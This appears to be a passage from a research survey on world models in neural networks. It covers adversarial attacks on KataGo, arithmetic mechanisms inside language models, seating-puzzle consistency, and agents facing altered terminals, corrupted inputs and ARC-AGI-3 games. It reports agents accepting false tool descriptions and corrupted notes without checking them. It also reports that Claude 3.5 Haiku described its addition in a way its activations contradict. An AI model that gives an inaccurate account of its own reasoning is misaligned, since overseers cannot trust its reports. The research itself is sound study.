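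The final adversary had trained against much more search, and it set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the loop could be captured, compared with 6.4 in the earlier adversary's games. Each extra move multiplies the number of lines a search must check, so if every turn offered three plausible moves, two more turns would mean nine times as many. The network's estimates also guide the search, so the search may spend little time on a group the network wrongly rates as safe.

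Search helped KataGo partly by making its moves harder for the adversary to predict. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. When KataGo used 1 million visits, the adversary lost nine of 50 games, but in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five positions.

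Tseng and colleagues found the same division between shallow and deep traps. One adversary's win rate against the nine-round program fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096. The strongest adversaries' win rates fell much more slowly, and a defended program needed a larger increase in search to beat them than to beat a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo 1 billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

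## Language models on arithmetic and seating puzzles

Unlike the networks in the earlier cases, which each learned one game, map or physical system, a pretrained language model learns from text of every kind, and sums and logic puzzles are a small part of it. Studies have found that such models combine many partial rules when they answer short sums in a single step. In a test with seating puzzles, language models from 2023 and 2024 often gave different answers about the same situation when it was described by different statements. Writing out intermediate steps could in principle overcome both weaknesses, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

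### Locating the neurons that add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open language models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and 32 layers. Llama3-8B treats every whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so given "226 − 68 =", it has to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, such as 21 + 17. The component mattered if this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network's layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for correct answers.

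Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule:

- *Range* neurons fire when one of the numbers or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- *Remainder* neurons fire when a number leaves a certain remainder, for example when the result is divisible by 8.
- *Digit* neurons fire for numbers with particular digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- *Equality* neurons fire when the two numbers are the same. In subtraction, some of them promote the answer 0.

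These rules, together with a fifth kind that occurs only in division, covered 91 per cent of the important neurons. The standard was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as following a rule if the rule fitted about 60 per cent of the problems that activated the neuron most strongly.

### How partial rules produce 254

Take the sum 182 + 72. One neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B fires when a sum lies between about 240 and 270, and it mainly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259. Suppose that a second neuron promotes every number ending in 4, and a third every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. If each neuron has one vote, some of the candidates score as follows:

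| Candidate | From 250 to 259 | Ends in 4 | Remainder of 2 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 244 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 252 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 254 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 324 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

254 is the only number that all three neurons boost, although no single neuron identifies it. It would still rank first without the last-digit neuron, but without the range neuron it would tie with 184, 324 and other numbers spaced 70 apart.

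The real network has far more neurons, and their votes differ in strength. Some neurons respond to just one of the two numbers and seem to pass information on to later layers. One of them fires if either number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 182 and 72 do.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off equally many neurons for rules that did not apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined.

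With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions and 84 per cent of multiplications right. It made errors because the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, not because too few rules applied.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. A complete and accurate set of such rules would always be right, as with Othello-GPT's flanking patterns, because a number's approximate size and last digit can identify it exactly. The better evidence for a heuristic bundle is that many neurons fail to fire in cases their rule should cover.

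### A clock with ten hours

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that models add by a more unified method. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied sums of numbers below 100 in three models of similar size, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. The models' activations represent each number as a position on a line, which gives its size, and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

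On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 36 has the same position as 6, at 216 degrees, and 59 has the same position as 9, at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn and 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95.

To test this, the researchers replaced the activities of about 4,600 important neurons in GPT-J with values calculated from the line and circles. The model kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real values. But they could not find the step that combines the two angles. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which they suggest may use several methods at once.

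The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that reads a circle of period 5 responds to every fifth number, so Nikankin and colleagues would class it as a remainder neuron. The remaining disagreement is whether the rules are a loose collection or parts of one systematic code.

In the online Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic report a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses a memorised table to find that the sum ends in 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

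The model also uses the table outside explicit sums. The feature for 6 and 9 helped it work out that volume 36 of a journal came out in 1995. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama-3 models use the same heuristic neurons when the same arithmetic problems are written in symbols, Python code and words. They found a common core of these neurons, but accuracy depended heavily on the format. On 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B was right 75 per cent of the time in symbols, 97 per cent in code and 65 per cent in words.

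They then took problems that a model solved in code or words but not in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. They conclude that the formats share one mechanism, which is sometimes in the wrong state. But the copied activations may already contain the right answer, so the experiment does not show how the failed run went wrong. The model's rules are broader than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, but it does not apply them equally well to every version of a question.

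### Carrying before the digits arrive

In longer sums, a model that writes the answer from left to right has to predict the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models do this with a heuristic that uses only the next column to the right.

When adding two numbers, the digits in the column to the right determine the carry unless they add up to 9. With three numbers, the carry into that column can be as high as 2, so its digits don't determine the carry out when they add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. If the digits are random, the share of columns that leave the carry undetermined doubles from 10 to 20 per cent.

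Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. They found that its activations represent the carry as a continuous quantity:

carry potential = (sum of next column) / 10 + (sum of the column after) / 100 + …

The true carry is the whole-number part of the potential. For the hundreds digit of 333 + 333 + 333, the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so the carry is 0. Changing the last number to 334 raises the potential to 1.00 and the carry to 1.

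Wen and colleagues fitted a formula in which the model's estimate of the potential has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under this formula, a potential of 0.99 leads to a wrong digit about 42 per cent of the time, and a potential of 1.5 almost never does. The model's actual errors also clustered near whole numbers, and the formula explained 80 per cent of the variation in error rates.

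This is consistent with a one-column lookahead. The next column changes the potential in steps of 0.1, which are larger than the typical error, but the column after that changes it in steps of 0.01, which the error mostly hides.

Carrying also seems to be the main weakness. About 86 per cent of the model's digits were correct. When the researchers used a probe to read each column's sum from the activations and combined it with the true carry, accuracy rose to 96 per cent. When they read the carry from the activations too, accuracy was only about 87 per cent.

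### Three people in three seats

While the arithmetic studies examine the models' internals, Vafa and colleagues tested language models through their outputs, applying their compression and distinction tests to puzzles about three people in three seats. Each puzzle is a list of statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of arrangements that the statements so far allow, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one of those arrangements.

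Three people can sit in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Suppose the first statement is that A is in seat 1. This leaves ABC and ACB. The second statement is that B is two seats away from A. Only ACB fits both statements, so the puzzle is fully specified.

For the compression test, consider two different descriptions:

1. A is in seat 2.
2. B is two seats away from C.

Both descriptions leave exactly two seating orders, BAC and CAB, so the same further statements are valid after either. For example, "B is in seat 1" is possible after both, while "C is in seat 2" is impossible. A model that accepts "C is in seat 2" after one description and rejects it after the other fails the test.

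| Model | Fully specified puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the compression test for only 21 per cent of states. The test is strict, since a state passes only if the model's answers are consistent on all five sampled statements. If its errors were independent, this score would correspond to about 84 per cent of single judgements being right, which is still poor for a world with only six arrangements.

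The two tasks also make different demands. When only one arrangement is left, any statement that could be true must be true. When several remain, the model has to consider all of them, and it may sometimes reject a possible statement merely because the clues don't prove it. GPT-4's perfect score on puzzles with only one arrangement left could not have revealed this kind of mistake.

All eight models are several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the test on the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The most similar study is a 2025 workshop paper, *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, about GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they changed the wording or language of a prompt, but often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different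 prompts that relied on the same information.

### Exact procedures on the page

When a model writes out its steps, it has to compute only a small sum at each one. To add 333, 333 and 334 from the right, it can write that the units make 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The tens then make 9 + 1 = 10, and so do the hundreds. The model can read each carry from what it has written instead of relying on an uncertain estimate. Rules that are reliable on small sums are then enough for much longer numbers, if the model copies digits correctly and keeps track of its position.

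A written list can do the same for a seating puzzle. After either description in the example, the model could write "BAC, CAB". If it judged the next statement from this list alone, and always answered the same input in the same way, it would give the same answer after both descriptions. The list would then hold the state, and the model would pass the compression test even if a heuristic bundle carried out every step. Writing also lets the model perform more steps in sequence, because each new token gets its own pass through the layers.

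But the models scored low even though Vafa and colleagues had prompted all eight to reason step by step. A model prompted this way may still fail to list every possibility, or may not rely on the list afterwards, since the original statements remain in its input. Reasoning may also help less in unfamiliar cases, as it did in the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues. Later training may have made written reasoning much more dependable, but a direct test would have to compare the same model's consistency with and without written reasoning.

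The steps also have to come before the answer. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 for 36 + 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its activations showed that it had instead used the rough estimate and the last-digit table. The explanation came too late to affect the answer, but if the model had written the same steps first, it could have used the written carry when adding the tens.

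## Language-model agents when the environment changes

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it decides that it has finished. This is closer to pursuing a goal in an open-ended setting than the earlier cases, in which a model gave a single answer to a sum or a seating puzzle. It also gives the agent chances to notice and correct mistakes. In two studies from autumn 2026, changing one fact about the environment or the instructions cut agents' success by between a fifth and two-fifths on average. Some agents lost far less, and by the end of the year the best scored close to 100 per cent on games whose rules they had to discover.

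### Four causes of failure

A final score shows that an agent failed but not why. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, point out that two agents with the same score may fail in different ways, and so run into different problems in real use. Suppose an agent has to leave a building whose usual exit is locked today. There is a notice on the door, and another exit is open round the corner. The agent could fail for four reasons:

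- *A wrong map.* The agent's picture of the building still shows the usual exit as open.
- *A right map not used.* The agent's activations or notes contain the fact that the exit is locked, but this has no effect on its choice of route.
- *No attempt to check.* Reading the notice or pushing the door would reveal the problem, but the agent does neither.
- *A poor plan.* The agent knows which exit is open and takes a route that never gets there.

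"Map" here means any representation of how an environment works, including how a piece of software behaves. The causes can overlap, since an agent that never checks will often keep a wrong map. Researchers can partly separate them by telling the agent the true facts. An agent that then succeeds had lacked those facts, while one that still fails either did not use them or planned badly.

### A map decoded from a grid-walking agent

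*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's moves with a map read from its activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, one token per square, and moved one square to try to reach a goal. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. About 87 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest path. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

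To decode the map, the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the agent began to reason. They combined these with the coordinates of one square and trained a small network to predict whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produced a map.

The maps had roughly 70 per cent of squares right, and 76 per cent on 11 × 11 grids. They were blurred, with several squares around the true position labelled as the agent or the goal, and they showed walls poorly. The best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

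Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, because a linear probe was right for only 39 per cent of squares on 11 × 11 grids. The probe's failure is weak evidence about the encoding. A linear probe can only add a contribution from the coordinates to one from the activations, so it could not reproduce an arbitrary layout of walls no matter how clearly the activations encoded it.

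The researchers then asked whether moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map.

| Obstacle density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
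| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of all moves and 57.9 per cent of mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The numbers support this only in part. Some mistaken moves would fit any map by chance. On an open grid with the goal diagonally away, two of the four moves are optimal, so about half of all moves would fit an unrelated map. In a maze without loops, about a quarter would. The figures for nearly open grids are well above these levels, but the figure for mazes, where the agent made most of its mistakes, is not far above a quarter.

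The decoded map also disagreed with many correct moves. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that about 8 per cent of all moves were wrong on the true grid but right on the decoded map, and about 13 per cent were the reverse. The agent evidently had better information than the probe recovered, as expected given that the true grid was still in its prompt. The researchers also allowed up to ten candidate positions each for the agent and the goal. This accounted for more of the moves, but almost any ten guesses would have done the same.

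Their interventions, which replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere, leave the same doubt. The agent's moves changed only when every layer was replaced at once, either at the tokens that spelled out the grid or at the token just before the move. Editing single layers at the end of the prompt, where the map had been decoded, had no effect. The experiment could separate a wrong map from a poor plan if the agent relied on the decoded map, but nobody has shown that the agent does.

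A behavioural test gives clearer evidence of poor planning. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was gone but the key remained, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The agent could see the whole grid, so it had the information it needed. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the stated goal.

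After the agent had reasoned, the accuracy of decoding the map from its activations fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy for its next move rose from 42 to 66 per cent. The best decoder recovered the exact next five moves in only 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore contained some information about a plan, most of it about the next few moves.

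### Maps that models build and then fail to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use a map that it has just built from its input. They arranged unrelated words in a grid and showed the model a long random walk in which each word followed one of its neighbours. In four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, the activations for neighbouring words became more alike as the walk went on, until their arrangement resembled the grid.

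Suppose one column of the grid reads *lamp, river, coin, desk* from top to bottom. After the walk, the model sees several examples of a rule, such as *lamp → coin*, and has to complete *river →*. The rule is "two squares down", so the answer is *desk*. The walk never places *river* next to *desk*, so the model cannot answer by repeating a pair it has seen.

The open models did badly. Their best results, on 4 × 4 grids, were about 40 per cent. When the researchers instead listed every word with its coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent, so an inability to learn the rule does not explain most of the failures. The grid-like arrangement was also weaker in the activations for the example words than in those for the same words during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning they are present but do not help with the new task.

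The models also struggled after an even smaller change. They reliably named a legal next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but not when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The grid was equally clear in their activations in both cases, which is the most direct evidence that a model can have a correct map without using it. However, words that often occur close together might acquire similar activations even if the model has no map it could use for anything else.

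The researchers also tested four reasoning models from 2025, since superseded: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models answered almost perfectly when they received the coordinates. When asked what structure had produced a walk, they often recognised a grid of the right size, but not always, even under lenient marking. Their difficulty therefore lay in building the map or in using it. Lepori and colleagues could not tell which without access to the models' activations.

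A model can learn a much more precise map from training than from reading a prompt, but it may still be unable to use that map after a detour. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and direction between pairs of places in an invented city. The city had 1,024 places and a square grid of roads one kilometre apart. For new pairs of places, the model's distance estimates were off by 0.11 per cent on average, and a probe could locate each place to within about 1.2 kilometres.

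The model then trained on descriptions of shortest routes. These included routes linking a group of 200 places to places outside the group, but none between two places within it. The model still found the exact shortest route between two places in the group 84 per cent of the time. In a separate test with places that had appeared in no training routes, it never found the exact route, though it generally headed in the right direction.

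For their detour test, Xia and colleagues took 10,000 routes that the model had got right and changed one step in each:

| Change to one step | Next road valid | Average distance from destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A different road | 12% | 27 km |
| A different distance | 59% | 20 km |
| The opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

The model recovered better at places where the training routes often turned. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model lacked accurate information about either its exact position or the roads available there. Beckmann and colleagues separated these two faults in the taxi model by reading its position during failed rides. Xia and colleagues ran their position probe only on undisturbed routes, where its average error was 3 kilometres, or three blocks. That is too coarse to identify the right intersection, so this test cannot distinguish the two faults.

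### One broken assumption in a terminal task

Real agents often work in a terminal, a text window in which they type commands to a computer. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built a procedure called AGNI that breaks one assumption behind a successful strategy. For instance, an agent may assume that it can save files in a certain folder, and AGNI makes that folder read-only. The procedure works as follows:

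1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. Tasks that it never solves drop out.
2. A second copy of GPT-5.5 lists assumptions that the successful attempts relied on but the instructions did not guarantee.
3. A third copy changes the environment so that one assumption is false. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same.
4. AGNI keeps the new task only if the old reference solution fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight new attempts.

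The agent is not told about the change. The researchers tested seven models on pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in two of the collections.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
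| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% | 46.6% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 13.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.0% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 21.1% | 6.9% |

On average, success fell from 84 to 53 per cent in Endless Terminals, from 56 to 40 per cent in Terminal-Bench 2, and from 64 to 38 per cent in the third collection, TB-Lite. Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five percentage points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but lost to it by twelve on the changed ones. More reasoning between actions raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 42 to 62 per cent, but Kimi-2.6 did best with a medium amount.

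The absolute size of these drops depends on how the tasks were chosen, because AGNI searches for changes that defeat a known strategy. The drops therefore do not measure how often ordinary software changes would defeat an agent. GPT-5.5 may also have an advantage, because only tasks it had solved at least once were changed.

### Two attempts at the same archive

In one Endless Terminals task, the agent must pack two files, *app.log* and *error.log*, into an archive with no folder names before their file names, then extract *error.log* and compute its checksum. The usual tool is the program *tar*. In the changed environment, the TAR_OPTIONS setting makes *tar* add "raw/" to the start of every file name in the archive.

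Singh and colleagues compare two attempts by GPT-5.4-mini at this task. In both, it packed the files, tried to extract *error.log* and received a message that the archive contained no such file. It then listed the contents and found *raw/app.log* and *raw/error.log*. In one attempt, it identified an inherited setting as a possible cause, cleared TAR_OPTIONS, rebuilt the archive and confirmed the names before continuing. All four tests passed. In the other, it repeated the original command, got the same *raw/* prefix and stopped, and three tests failed.

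In the failed attempt, the agent was wrong about how *tar* behaved on this computer. It looked at the archive and saw evidence of its mistake, but did not work out the cause. Not checking at all is a different failure, and even GPT-5.5 sometimes made it. Another task was to build a login service that a hidden setting would crash at startup. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 confirmed that the finished program file existed but never launched it, and all ten tests failed.

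When the instructions stated the change without explaining how to deal with it, agents recovered between 59 and 82 per cent of the lost performance, depending on the model, and 72 per cent on average. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change. The rest came from planning poorly or failing to use the information once they had it.

A further analysis used a GPT-5.5 judge to assess how far each attempt got in dealing with the change. The judge recorded whether the agent had recognised that something was unusual, diagnosed the cause and revised its strategy.

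| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 recognised the change equally often, but Grok-4.20 dropped 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Models that adapted poorly were also more likely to retry a failed approach. Upreti and colleagues describe the general pattern as monitoring without control, meaning that a model has a sign that something is wrong but doesn't use it to choose its next action.

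Of all the agent studies, this one best separates the causes of failure. Telling agents about the change shows how much of the failure came from not knowing about it, and the stages distinguish agents that missed the evidence from those that saw it and drew no useful conclusion. But one model assigned the stages based on what another model wrote and did, and the study did not examine activations, so it would not have detected an agent that represented the changed fact internally without acting on it.

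### Practice with changed environments

Singh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. Most of their runs used GRPO, a standard method. One used ECHO, which its developers describe as a way for terminal agents to learn world models. The table shows results on Endless Terminals tasks not used in training.

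| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| GRPO, original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| ECHO, original tasks only | 68.7% | 26.3% |
| GRPO, half original and half changed tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| The same, with the purpose of each action stated | 64.3% | 37.9% |

In the last row, the model had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for particular patterns of these labels raised the score on changed tasks by at most one point.

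Training with changed tasks more than doubled GRPO's success on them while hardly lowering its success on the original tasks. ECHO achieved nearly as much without training on any changed tasks, though a 42-point gap remained between its scores on the original and changed tasks. The same pipeline produced the changed tasks for training and testing, so the test tasks were new but the kind of change was familiar. On TB-Lite, which was not used in training, training on both versions of each task raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 per cent. The model was already weak on TB-Lite, so this result is poor evidence either way about how far the skill transfers.

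Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, found a similar benefit from training with unreliable users and tools. Simulated users made vague or inconsistent requests, and tools returned errors or incomplete and misleading results. As the model learned to cope, the researchers made these disturbances more frequent and severe. On shop-assistant tasks with disturbances, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts before training, 32 per cent after training without disturbances and 36 per cent after training with them. It also improved on undisturbed tasks. Here too, the test disturbances resembled those in training.

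### Altered inputs that agents accept

AGNI changes the computer and leaves the agent's instructions intact. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead alters one part of the information that reaches the agent: the user's request, the written procedure, the record of earlier conversation, or the description of the available tools. For each of these, it removes something necessary, adds something irrelevant or replaces something true with something false, which gives 12 kinds of change. Every altered task can still be completed. When a necessary fact has been removed, the agent can often ask a simulated user for it.

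Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, each task once in its original form and once with each kind of change. APEX-Agents has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law and gives partial credit. Toolathlon has tasks that use several software applications and gives credit only for complete success.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, original | Toolathlon, altered |
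|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 32.0 | 23.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 16.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
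| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 24.0 | 18.7 |

Every model scored lower on both benchmarks after the changes. The average score fell by 21.8 per cent of its original value on APEX-Agents and by 26.4 per cent on Toolathlon. More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best model on the original APEX-Agents tasks, lost almost half its score when those tasks were changed. Changes to the written procedure lowered scores the most on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request had by far the largest effect.

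In one task, altering the input led the agent to a wrong answer. The agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its annual earnings, and the buyer is paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million a year. The added value is therefore (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. The researchers deleted the figure 17.1 from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, calculated the purchase price (4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million), and reported it as the added value. The request included an instruction to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which the agent dismissed as irrelevant.

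Xu and colleagues examined all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task and failed an altered version. In 27, the agent never wrote that any value or conclusion might be wrong. In two it expressed a passing doubt, and in one it stated a problem and gave up without asking the user. It never suggested in any of the 30 cases that its instructions, notes or tools might be faulty. The most common first error, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer.

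This is good evidence that one agent often failed without showing any suspicion, but it does not show how often agents in general question their inputs. The 30 cases come from 13 tasks and one model, which had the largest loss on APEX-Agents. Xu and colleagues did not examine successful runs in the same way, so they cannot say whether voicing doubt helps. The model also attempted each version of a task only once, so some of the 30 failures may have been due to ordinary variation between attempts.

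A separate analysis of Hunyuan-3-High suggests why agents miss some errors. False tool descriptions lowered its success by 21 points, whereas listing a non-existent tool or hiding a real one lowered it by only about 5. A tool with a false description still runs, without the error message that a call to a non-existent tool produces. With 19 to 23 cases per group, the difference is only suggestive.

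The agent's success on the original tasks shows that it usually had the necessary skill, so a general inability to plan is an unlikely explanation. In the acquisition case, the correct figure was available to the agent, so the immediate cause was that it didn't check. The scores alone don't show whether an agent failed to check or held a false belief that it had no easy way to correct.

### Games that come without rules

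ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests whether agents can build a map of an unfamiliar environment. Its tasks are small visual games with no stated rules or goal. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games and 110 that the organisers hold back. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level depends on the number of actions. If a good first-time human player needs 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. An agent that solves levels slowly can therefore get a very low score.

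In early results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The blog post *gap between human frontier models* summarises two faults that the organisers found in models' play, both of which involve a mistaken understanding of the game. Models sometimes understood the local effect of an action but did not turn it into a correct general rule, and sometimes they applied ideas from familiar games that did not fit.

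Scores then rose quickly, largely because of changes to the harness, the program that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30 to 100 per cent with a fuller agent system. EconoTimes (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter for its developer's own system. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with such an adapter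 in results from 4 December.

These results show that current agents can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game and pursue its goal about as efficiently as a capable person. If the same model does far better when it can see its own past reasoning, many of its earlier failures must have come from losing what it had already learned rather than from an inability to work out the rules. The taxi model similarly lost track of its position even though its map was accurate.

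Some developers build the checking into the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent, Retrodict, that must show that a proposed rule explains everything it has recorded so far before it makes more moves. Another agent, Tycho, can have a separate builder write a program that simulates the game, test it against the evidence and use it to plan. Tycho scored 100 per cent on the public games. In such a system, the world model is a program that sits outside the neural network and that anyone can read and test.

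An agent that succeeds at these games may still cope poorly with the changes in the terminal and office tasks. It starts an ARC-AGI-3 game with no rules to rely on, so it has to explore. When it packs an archive or reads a client's notes, it has good reason to expect the usual behaviour, and in the changed tasks it has to notice for itself that this expectation is wrong.

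## What the cases share and where they differ

Every system in the earlier cases does well on familiar inputs. They differ in what researchers found inside them, what makes them fail, and whether anything repairs them.

| Case | Familiar inputs | Found inside | What breaks it | What helps |
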